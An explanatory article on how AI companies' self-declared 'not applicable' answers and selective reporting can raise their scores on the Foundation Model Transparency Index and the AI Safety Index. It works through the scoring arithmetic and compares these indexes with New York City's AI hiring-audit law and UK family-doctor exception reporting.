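# How self-declared non-applicability and selective reporting can inflate AI transparency and safety scores

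## What are AI transparency and safety scores, and who supplies the answers?

AI transparency and safety scores are ratings of companies that develop AI models. An outside body, such as a university group or a non-profit, writes a list of questions about a company's practices, gathers answers and awards points for them. It then publishes the company's total, usually beside those of its competitors. Some scores measure how much a company tells the public about its models, while others try to measure how well it manages the risks.

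AI companies supply many of the answers themselves, so they can affect a score in two ways without changing how they build or test a model. A company can make a non-applicability claim, stating that a question does not apply to it or to its model. It can also report selectively, choosing what to disclose after it has seen or can guess which results look good. Clinical trials have a similar weakness because the people who run a trial often decide which outcomes to publish, and medical researchers were studying the consequences long before anyone scored AI companies.

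### How answers become a total

A rating of this kind is a composite score. Its smallest part is the item, a single question or criterion, for example whether the developer discloses how much energy it used to train a model. The full set of items, with the rules for awarding and combining points, is the rubric. Each item carries a weight, which fixes how much it counts. The scorer multiplies the points on each item by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the most that a developer could have earned:

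score = 100 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x is the share of the available points that the developer earned on an item, w is the item's weight and n is the number of items. If every weight is 1, the denominator is n, so a developer that satisfies three items out of five scores 60. Suppose the designers then double the weight of two of the five items, and the developer satisfies only one of those two. Its score falls to 100 × 4/7, or about 57, although nothing about the developer has changed. The designers choose the items, the weights and the denominator, while the values of x depend on evidence, which the developer can influence.

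### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models. These are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers or others can adapt to many uses. A company gets one point for each of the index's 100 indicators it satisfies, with no partial credit.

The third edition of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and the developer's policies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Points from any part of the list count equally towards the total,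 so companies with similar scores can have disclosed very different things. OpenAI, for example, scored 35 with at most 3 of the 34 upstream points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Who supplied the answers | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The index team, from public sources | The original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies, in written reports | The same 100 |
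| December 2025 | 13 | about 41 | 7 companies in written reports; the index team for the other 6 | 55 new, 36 derived from older ones, 9 unchanged |

The averages are not strictly comparable across editions. Between the first two, the indicators stayed the same, but the answers came from company reports instead of the team's own internet searches. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain that they made this change partly because searches might miss information and partly because searching took a great deal of work. They reasoned that developers know their own models best and have a strong incentive to present them well, so their reports should be complete. This is a fair reason to expect companies to omit little that would earn them a point, but it does not prevent them from earning points too easily. The reports did add new information.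 On average, each company disclosed information on 16.6 indicators for the first time, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise in the average score.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team replaced or rewrote most of the indicators and made several stricter, which can lower a company's score even if it discloses as much as before. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". The new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. Some of the decline, however, came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its provider of computing power, but neither company disclosed that information in 2025.

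Participation also fell in 2025, to 30% of the companies contacted from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the index. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer). The team used public material to compile reports on six more that it judged too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). The remaining ten received no score, so the average of about 41 covers only thirteen companies.

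One company that declined to take part told the team that it did not view itself as an AI developer, which amounts to claiming that none of the 100 indicators applied to it. Another considered this type of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A third said that its staff were too busy.

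For the six companies without reports of their own, the team searched websites, technical papers, code repositories and regulatory filings, and also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information that the human searchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company on average, and missed information they had found on 8. Some information that appears to be missing from the team-written reports may therefore have been public but overlooked. This must have been a larger problem in 2023, when the team gathered every answer itself without an agent. In 2025, company-written reports scored about twice as high as team-written ones, and incomplete searching is one of several possible reasons.

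### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential safety here means readiness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

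Staff at the institute compile the evidence on each company, and seven outside experts in AI research and governance use it to give each company a letter grade in each domain they cover. No one scores the individual indicators. The letters convert to numbers as in American universities, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F.

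How much a missing answer lowers an AI Safety Index score depends partly on the domain, because domains count equally whatever their size. The four indicators on existential safety together weigh as much as the ten on information sharing. Within a domain, the experts use their own judgement rather than fixed weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. As a result, nobody outside the panel can work out the effect of a missing answer, whereas a blank on the FMTI always loses exactly one point.

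The evidence comes mostly from public documents, many of them written by the companies, along with news reports, outside research and safety tests run by other organisations. To fill gaps, the institute sent each company a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblower protection, outside testing before release, and internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

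The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places, which is what one would expect if experts tend to mark down companies they know little about. Answering may not have put them there, though. Companies with more safety work to describe have more reason to answer, and taking part is one of the ten indicators on information sharing, so some connection is built into the rubric. The gap between the two groups is also small, with Z.ai in fifth place at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud in sixth at 0.87.

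### A score for disclosure is not a score for safe conduct

A company earns most FMTI points by disclosing information to the public. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM published its model's results on a set of safety tests, including 0.81 for avoiding leaks of personal information, on a scale where higher is better. A much worse result would have earned the same point, because the indicator concerns whether the developer tests for risks and publishes the results. A few indicators depend on conduct, such as whether the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or pays outsiders who report flaws. But a company could in principle score very well while fully describing poor practices.

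The AI Safety Index is meant to grade the practices themselves. Its risk assessment domain, for instance, covers only tests that a company has carried out, not those it has merely promised. But the experts rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish about those tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that the institute has to assume official reports are truthful. The index can therefore underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one with good documentation.

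The institute, for example, leaves out what companies invest in protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The FMTI has an indicator for this protection, and eight of the thirteen companies earned the point in 2025 by describing their security measures. The index team did not check whether those measures would prevent theft.

### Five states behind a blank

A scorer may find no satisfactory answer to an item for at least five different reasons. One FMTI indicator can illustrate all of them. It covers how a developer pays the people who produce new training data for a model, where those people live and what protections they have.

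- Done but not disclosed: the developer has set terms of pay and protection for these workers and keeps them private.
- Not done: the developer uses such workers and has arranged no protections, so it has none to describe.
- Not known to the developer: a contractor hired the workers and has not passed on the terms.
- Truly inapplicable: nobody produced new data for this model.
- Falsely declared inapplicable: people did produce new data for the model, and the developer states that nobody did.

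The difference between the first two states matters for safety, but both score zero. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 FMTI published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. The other nine may have run tests without publishing them, or run none. Wan and colleagues point to an incentive not to publish risk results, which may expose a company to lawsuits, whereas good capability results help to sell a model. This incentive makes undisclosed tests plausible but does not show that any exist. Sometimes a company removes the doubt by saying that it is withholding information. Google did so for 30 indicators and gave reasons for some of them, such as protecting trade secrets.

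Developers commonly explain a missing answer by saying they lack the information, and often this is true. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may not know how much energy the training took. IBM and Writer, whose models run in other firms' products, reported that they lack key information about how people use those models. Since 2025 the FMTI team has awarded the point if a developer says it lacks the information and names the party it depends on for it. The team generally does the same when a contract forbids disclosure, if the company is clear about the obligation. This seems fair to smaller developers, who would otherwise lose points for facts they cannot obtain, but it also means a company can earn the point for energy use without the public learning anything about that use. Developers also negotiate their own contracts, so they have some control over what they are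 free to disclose.

The last two states are the hardest to tell apart because the developer's statement reads the same in both. In the 2024 edition, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. Those statements may all be accurate, but a reader who has only the transparency report cannot check them because the evidence is inside the company. The rubric determines how such a statement affects the score.

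Checking the facts cannot settle some other claims, because the disagreement is over what the item ought to cover. Mistral made one in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a news report on the July 2026 index. The company objected that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, because its customers can download the models, decide how to adapt and deploy them, and build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some force for safeguards that only the operator of a service can maintain, but much less for a published safety framework or tests before release, which a developer can provide however it distributes the model.

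### Inflation without deceit

A score is inflated when it is higher than the one the developer would receive if the scorer knew the facts behind every answer and every blank. This can happen without anyone lying. The employee who fills in the form may declare an item about data labor inapplicable because they don't know that a contractor hired people to label data. A company may also sincerely read an item more narrowly than intended.

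Companies can also raise their scores by putting more effort into their responses. After the first round of scoring in 2025, the FMTI team sent every company its provisional result and invited a reply. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Much of this may be good disclosure, in which case the higher scores are more accurate. But a company with the staff to argue over individual indicators gains points relative to one that has the same practices and does not reply, so part of the difference in their scores reflects how much work each put into the index.

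The form itself can show companies which details will earn a point and which they can leave out. For 2025 the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and answers became more uniform and more closely matched the exact elements that earn a point. Almost every answer from IBM, the highest scorer in the history of the index, followed the format of the examples. IBM did what the team had asked, and it disclosed things that no other company did.

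## How does a "not applicable" answer change a score?

When a developer declares an item inapplicable, the scorer has to decide how to count it, and the choice can change the total by many points. Suppose a rubric has N items worth one point each, and a developer satisfies D of them and declares another A inapplicable. The scorer can drop the A items from the denominator, award the points for them, or give no points for them. The last option, called zero-scoring, treats a non-applicability claim like any other missing answer.

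| Rule | Score out of 100 | N = 100, D = 40, A = 20, all claims accepted | Same developer, if only 5 of the 20 claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the item | 100 × D/(N − A) | 50 | 42.1 |
| Give full credit | 100 × (D + A)/N | 60 | 45 |
| Zero-score it | 100 × D/N | 40 | 40 |

The third column shows the score when the scorer accepts every "not applicable" claim, which is 40 under zero-scoring, 50 under exclusion and 60 under full credit. The last column shows the score when the scorer knows that 15 of the claims are false and counts those items as failures. The difference between the two columns is the inflation, which is 7.9 points under exclusion, 15 under full credit and zero under zero-scoring.

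No claim of non-applicability can raise D/N, so zero-scoring is a truthful scoring rule, meaning that withholding information never raises the score. But it penalizes a developer whose 20 claims are all true, because that developer cannot score above 80 however much it discloses. The three totals also measure different things. Exclusion gives the share of relevant items that the developer satisfies, full credit gives the share of all items for which a reader knows the developer's status, and zero-scoring gives the share of all items that the developer satisfies.

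How much a developer gains from a false "not applicable" claim depends on the scoring rule. Under full credit, each false claim on an item the developer would otherwise fail adds one point on a 100-item rubric, regardless of the developer's existing score. Under exclusion, developers with higher scores gain more. With 20 claims, a developer that satisfies 10 items rises from 10 to 12.5, one that satisfies 70 rises from 70 to 87.5, and one that satisfies none stays at 0.

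Full credit is never less generous than exclusion. As a fraction, the gap between them is

(D + A)/N − D/(N − A) = A(N − A − D) / (N(N − A))

where N − A − D is the number of items that the developer neither satisfies nor declares inapplicable. In the example that number is 40, and the gap is 20 × 40/(100 × 80), or ten points. It closes only if the developer makes no claims or has no failed items left.

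### Leaving out a weak item raises the average

Items often earn partial points, and the effect of exclusion then depends on how the missing item compares with the rest. Let m be a developer's average over n equally weighted items, and x its score on one of them. The total is nm, so the average of the remaining items is (nm − x)/(n − 1). Subtracting m gives the change that comes from leaving the item out:

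change in average = (m − x)/(n − 1)

The change is positive whenever x is below m. A developer can therefore raise its average by excluding any item on which it would score below that average, even if it would have earned some points on it. Excluding an item on which it would score above average lowers the average.

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), an audit of AI models that write computer code, contains a case of the second kind. The researchers used a language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how much 26 such models disclose about 20 ethical aspects of their development, from data licences to fair wages. The language model gave no answer for two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the aspect called Transparency, and the researchers left that aspect out instead of guessing. One of the two, judged only by its model card (the summary page that a developer publishes with a model), had 13 points over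 the other 19 aspects, an average of 0.68. The other 24 models averaged 4.79 on Transparency, so the missing rating would probably have been high. A 5 would have raised the average to 18/20, or 0.90.

OpenAI had no say in that exclusion, and a developer choosing its own exclusions would have been unlikely to pick this item. Xu and colleagues searched technical papers for keywords on each aspect. When they averaged the papers' scores, they counted 82 unrated cases as zero because the search found nothing relevant in the main text. They excluded 11 others because the keywords appeared only in a heading or the reference list, or because the language model gave no answer. They applied the same test to every developer, and it separated confirmed absences of disclosure from failures of measurement.

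The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, also decides for itself when something does not apply. Its scorecard for Microsoft's public summary of training data, *Phi-4* (2026), has percentages for qualities such as clarity and completeness in each section. One cell contains "N/A" instead of a number. Since N/A is neither a pass nor a zero, the natural way to total the row is to leave that cell out.

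The formula also shows why exclusion matters more in a short list. Take a rubric with six domains that count equally, as they do in the AI Safety Index. Suppose a developer satisfies half the items in a four-item domain and half in a ten-item domain. Excluding one failed item from the four-item domain raises its score from 50 to 66.7, which adds 2.8 points to the overall average. The same claim in the ten-item domain raises its score from 50 to 55.6 and adds only 0.9 points overall. A developer free to choose its exemptions would look first at the shortest domains. If it satisfied just one of four items and declared the other three inapplicable, it would score 100 in that domain. (The AI Safety Index itself has no such arithmetic, because its experts grade whole domains by judgement.)

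### Two developers can change places

Suppose developer P satisfies 48 of 100 items and makes no non-applicability claims, so it scores 48 under every rule. Developer Q, the one in the table, satisfies 40 items and claims that 20 others are not applicable. If the scorer accepts all the claims, Q scores 2 points higher than P under exclusion, 12 points higher under full credit, and 8 points lower under zero-scoring.

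If only five of Q's claims are true, its correct scores are 42.1, 45 and 40, and P should finish ahead under every rule. The fifteen false claims put Q ahead under exclusion and full credit. P might have been able to make some of the same claims, but it loses its place because it answered the items as ordinary ones, or because nobody at the company thought to claim an exemption.

### How the FMTI credits absence

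The FMTI does not exclude indicators from a company's score. In 2024 some companies asked the index team to mark certain indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business models. Bommasani and colleagues explain that they could not consider this because their method scores each indicator as only one or zero. Every company was still scored out of 100, which keeps totals within an edition comparable. On many indicators, however, a developer could earn the point by stating that it did not do the thing in question, which would help its score more than an exclusion.

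Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the transparency report on the company's Granite model, includes the index team's scoring notes for 2023 and 2024. Under these notes, a developer could earn the point on data augmentation (adding to the training data, for example with computer-generated text) by reporting that it did not augment its data, the point on filtering harmful data by reporting that it did no filtering, and the point on outside partners by reporting that it developed the model alone. A developer could even earn a point on labour protections by reporting that it does not protect its workers.

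These rules make sense for an index of transparency because they give full credit to a developer that admits it did no filtering, which is useful and unflattering information. If the admission scored zero, the developer would get the same score as one that stayed silent, and would have no reason to make it.

Reporting that a practice was absent can make a company look better. A company that says it employed no outside workers avoids questions about low pay and distressing tasks, whereas falsely saying that it left harmful material in its data would do little for its reputation. The scorer awards a point for either statement, but a false or careless claim about workers is much more tempting.

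A company's statement that something is absent can also depend on a narrow reading of the indicator. IBM earned its 2024 point on outside partners with the sentence "No third parties were involved." Yet the same report lists Webhose, an outside data provider, among the model's 20 data sources. IBM's statement is accurate only if a data supplier does not count as involved in developing the model. That reading is defensible, since the indicator is about partners and not suppliers, but another company could reasonably have named Webhose.

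Under the FMTI's rules, a developer gets credit for an absence only if it states the absence explicitly. In 2024, companies that release their models' weights often missed points on safety mitigations because they did not say that they had applied none. Two developers with identical practices could therefore differ by a point because only one said so. The scorers did not always enforce this rule. IBM received one of its 64 points for disclosing any additional dependencies, such as outside search engines or software tools that the model needs. The scoring note allows this point only if a developer describes its dependencies or makes clear that it has none, but Stanford CRFM acknowledges in its report that IBM's technical paper does neither.

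### How many points can one statement earn?

A developer can answer several indicators with one fact. The 2024 edition had seven indicators on data labour, covering where in the process a developer used human labour, who employed the workers, where they lived, their wages, their instructions, their protections, and which outside partners helped to develop the model. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Microsoft, Mistral and BigCode (a collaboration with Hugging Face and ServiceNow) reported using no data labour from outside their own organisations. All three scored seven out of seven. The indicator on partners covers more than data labour, so a statement about workers could account for at most six of those points.

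IBM scored lower because it reported some human labour. It disclosed that people had written keyword lists to improve the model's fairness, and that it employed them. Those two disclosures and its sentence about third parties earned three points. IBM lost the other four because it did not disclose the workers' location, wages, instructions or protections. Stability AI disclosed that it used outside workers and what it paid them, and it too scored seven. The subdomain score does not show whether a company described its workers fully or reported having no outside workers.

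The effect on the topic's average was large. Developers earned 50% of the data-labour points in 2024, up from 17% the year before. Without the three developers that reported no outside labour, the 2024 figure falls to 36%. But removing six points from each of the three would lower the average total score on the index by only 1.3 points, compared with a 21-point rise between the two editions.

BigCode's place on the list of developers without outside data labour looks doubtful. In its technical paper on StarCoder, which Xu and colleagues quote, BigCode gave an hourly pay rate of $7.30 and said that the rate took account of minimum wages in different countries. BigCode may therefore have earned its point on wages by disclosing them, in which case fewer than six of its points came from stating that it used no outside labour.

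Mistral's rank among its competitors could depend on which of the three rules is used. It scored 55 in 2024, ahead of Anthropic on 51 and OpenAI on 49. Suppose six of its points came from the statement about labour. Zero-scoring would leave Mistral with 49, behind Anthropic and level with OpenAI. Under exclusion it would score 49/94, or 52.1, and stay ahead of both. This comparison leaves the other two scores unchanged, although they may also include points for absences.

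The 2025 edition has fewer indicators on the subject, so the same kind of statement earns fewer points. A single indicator now covers location, pay and protections, another covers the sources of new human-generated data, and a third covers the instructions to workers. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists the company's 2025 answers beside the points they earned. IBM stated that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data" and earned the point for sources. It answered the other two with "Not applicable" and a reference to an earlier question, and earned both points.

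IBM earned two more points by stating that it does not train its models on data from customers' use of its products. One was for the sources of such data and the other for how the company notifies users. At least five of its 95 points came from reporting that something was absent. Excluding those five items would give IBM 90 of 95 points, or 94.7%, and scoring them as zero would give it 90 of 100. IBM would still rank first in either case.

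IBM's answers still show how much can depend on how a developer categorises its data. IBM lists Scale, presumably the data-labelling company Scale AI, as one of four sources of licensed data, but the scoring note on new human-generated data gives Scale AI as an example of a source for that category. Both of IBM's answers can be true, because Scale could have licensed an existing dataset to IBM, and the note counts data as new only if the developer acquired it specifically for the model. The published answers don't show whether Scale's workers produced data for Granite. If they did, IBM should have named the source, described the workers' instructions and reported their pay, location and protections.

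### When a developer cannot answer

Since 2025, the FMTI has also given developers full credit for information that they lack or that their contracts forbid them to disclose. Wan and colleagues introduced this credit partly after discussions with companies. An answer that names the party holding the information at least tells a regulator or journalist whom to ask.

IBM used the rule on contracts when answering the indicator on payment for licensed data. It reported paying licence fees to three suppliers and said its contract with Webhose prohibited disclosure. The statement about Webhose matches the index team's sample answer almost word for word, with Webhose in place of the sample's unnamed suppliers. IBM earned the full point, the same score it would have earned by describing all four payments.

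Stanford CRFM's scoring note allows a developer the point on the conditions of workers who produce training data if it discloses that it is not aware of those conditions. A developer that never asked its contractor can therefore earn the same point as one that reports wages and protections in detail. Excluding the item from the first developer's total would at least give it a lower score than an otherwise identical developer that reports those details, unless both satisfied every other item.

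Refusing to answer is different from being unable to answer, and the index has become stricter about refusals. Bommasani and colleagues describe the early scoring as generous and say a developer could earn a point by explicitly disclosing that it did not share information about an indicator. In 2025, Mistral sent in no report, but the index team found a help page where the company says it does not communicate about its training datasets. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* cites the page and still gives Mistral zero for the indicator on how it acquires data.

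The current index thus gives a point to some developers that say they cannot disclose something, but not to a developer that refuses, even though the public learns equally little about the data from both. The distinction is reasonable if the obstacle is real. When the claimed obstacle is a contract, the scorer would need to see its terms to verify that.

### Unanswered surveys in the AI Safety Index

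The AI Safety Index has no formula for a missing survey answer. If a company does not reply, the experts still grade it on the survey's topics using the remaining evidence, and they do not automatically give it a zero.

Failing to take part does count against a company on the participation indicator. As a rough estimate, if an expert weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, which the index does not require, and gave the company 0 instead of 4.3 on participation, the domain grade would fall by 0.43 and the overall grade by about 0.07. That loss is small, but it is larger than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

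The larger effect probably comes from what experts assume about the unanswered questions. An expert who treats silence as a bad sign comes close to scoring those questions as zero, while one who grades only the available evidence comes close to excluding them. A company with something embarrassing to report would benefit more from staying silent under the second expert. Outsiders cannot tell which approach is more common without the experts' individual grades.

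### Choosing the best of several results

A developer can also raise a score by answering an item with its most favourable result. Suppose it runs a test k times, or tests k versions of a model that are all equally good. The results differ only by chance, are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The developer then publishes the highest. The expected size of the exaggeration, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely results scatter), is

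E(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

over all values of x. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the probability of a result below x. The formula considers each possible value of the best result, weighs it by the chance that one attempt lands there and the other k − 1 fall below it, and adds up the total.

| Attempts | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the true value | Chance that the best result is above the true value |
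|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |

If a model's true score is 70 and the standard deviation between attempts is 2 points, the best of five attempts will average about 72.3 and the best of ten about 73.1. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The published score is a real result, but a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot correct for them.

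Real attempts are rarely independent, because versions of one model tend to do well or badly together. If the correlation between any two results is r, the exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of five results is 0.82 standard deviations too high, and the best of ten is 1.09 too high. If some versions are better than others, part of the gain is real, provided the developer releases the version whose result it publishes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of a public chatbot ranking, examined this kind of selection among privately tested versions.

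Safety reports usually contain more than one result, and selecting which results to publish also inflates their average. Suppose a developer runs ten different tests and publishes the five best results. If it is equally good at all ten once the scores are on a common scale, the published average will be about 0.74 standard deviations too high.

How much selective reporting raises a score depends on the scoring criteria. A flattering result earns no more points than a poor one on the FMTI's risk evaluation indicator, but it can influence the experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index.

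The FMTI still allows selection at an earlier stage, because companies can influence which of their models it covers. In 2024 each company nominated its flagship model, with guidance to consider the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a company might have picked its most transparent model instead, and that they did not know enough about the companies' operations to check. If a company had five models whose transparency scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, nominating the most transparent one would put the company's score about 6 points above its average. In 2025 the participating companies chose their models in consultation with the index team.

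## What happens when organisations can exempt themselves or their cases?

Formulas can show how much a false exemption adds to a score, but not how often organisations claim one. Some evidence comes from other fields, where rules have let employers, doctors and schools decide which of their tools, patients or pupils count. The typical family doctor in the UK excluded few patients. Florida schools, especially those close to failing, removed more of their weak pupils from testing once results mattered. In New York, employers exempt themselves privately, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the exemptions are proper.

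### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

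The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets this test. Two employers can rent identical software and only one of them may need an audit, because the test depends on how much weight each gives to the scores.

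In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

That percentage is rough. Some audits were hard to find, and the researchers obtained two more by emailing the employers. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. However, the researchers sampled from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a trial run, which would push the figure up. Most employers on the list hire Cornell University graduates, and employers in other parts of the job market may behave differently.

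### A missing audit may be lawful

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer might not use such a tool, or it may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the one it uses. It may have put the audit on an obscure page or sent its notices by email. It may also be waiting for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or have decided to keep its audit private.

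As a result, nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Researchers can count the audits, but only the employers know whether they used covered tools. If the 14 employers with audits were the only ones of the 267 that did, the compliance rate would be 100%. If 140 did, it would be 10%.

Many of the exemptions are probably proper, since an employer that does not use an AI hiring tool has nothing to audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it uses such tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that other employers have also given up the tools because of the law.

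Other employers seem to have misread the law. They told job seekers that they do not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other criterion. Uncertainty can also lead employers to publish audits even when they believe the law does not apply to them. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

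### Which audits do employers publish?

Employers also have a reason to be selective about the audits they do commission. An audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a low ratio on a public website could help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to publish at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

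The researchers found 13 different audit reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began, although it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues say that their data cannot prove selective publication but are what one would expect if it were happening.

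The rules also let an auditor leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted 20% of their impact ratios for this reason. The rule is statistically sound, since a ratio based on a handful of applicants can vary widely by chance. But most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups, so the public can't see how the tools treat them.

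### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

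Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers or campaigners had already identified all 32 companies as having posted an audit. The comparison therefore shows that the city was bad at spotting defects in published audits, but it gives no information about employers that had exempted themselves. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it received few complaints and did little to look for violations itself.

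The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including closer reviews of posted audits, but declined to develop ways to find violations without a complaint. Its approach may be changing. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City*, told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, now that it has more money and staff. Public audits have remained few for a city of New York's size. Gerchick et al. (2025) knew of 44 audit reports by early November 2024.

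### Family doctors and their exceptions

The UK has far better records of how people use exemptions. In 2004 it began paying family doctors partly according to the care they gave patients with long-term conditions, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. One indicator is the share of a practice's patients with dementia who have had an annual review. Doctors may remove a patient from an indicator's denominator, which is called exception reporting.

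There are good reasons to allow exemptions. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* gives three examples: a patient already on the highest dose of a drug they can tolerate, one who has ignored three invitations to attend, and one who is terminally ill. Doctors may also except patients who refuse a test or treatment, or who need a service that is not available locally. Without such exceptions, a doctor would lose income for respecting a patient's refusal or sparing a dying patient a pointless check. Doctors might also be tempted to keep difficult patients off their lists. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, a systematic review, describes exception reporting as a way to counter that temptation.

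Most practices do not appear to have used exceptions heavily. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, a study of 8,970 practices, found that the median exception rate was under 6% after the first year. The rate varies with the kind of care, and *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions* reports a rate of around 8% for the annual dementia review in a typical practice.

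These rates limit how much a typical practice could have gained from false exceptions. Suppose a practice meets a target for 80 of its 100 patients, a true rate of 80%. If it improperly excepts six of the other 20, its reported rate rises to 80/94, or 85.1%. With eight improper exceptions it rises to 87.0%. The inflation is about five to seven points if every exception is false, and smaller if some of the patients really were dying, had refused treatment or had ignored their invitations.

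However, a median does not show how high the highest rates were. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, a study of Scottish practices, points out that doctors could except an unlimited number of patients, and that outside inspections were neither comprehensive nor of proven value. Local health bodies did monitor exceptions, and a practice with an unusually high or low rate had to have its data verified. These checks would tend to catch a practice that excepted a third of its patients, but not one that stayed near the average and chose its exceptions to raise its pay.

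*Do the UK government's new Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) scores adequately measure primary care performance?* raises the most worrying possibility, that doctors remove patients from the reported figures after missing a target for them. This selective reporting would make the practice's score look better without improving any patient's care.

It is not possible to tell how often this happens from the characteristics of the excepted patients. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, found that doctors were slightly more likely to except patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses, and that excepted patients were more likely to die within a year. Proper exceptions would produce much the same pattern, since terminal illness is a permitted reason and frail patients tolerate fewer drugs. But a doctor trying to raise a score would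 except many of the same patients, because they are the ones for whom a doctor is most likely to miss a target. Either way, the remaining patients are healthier than the full list, so a practice's reported rate is a poor guide to the care of its sickest patients.

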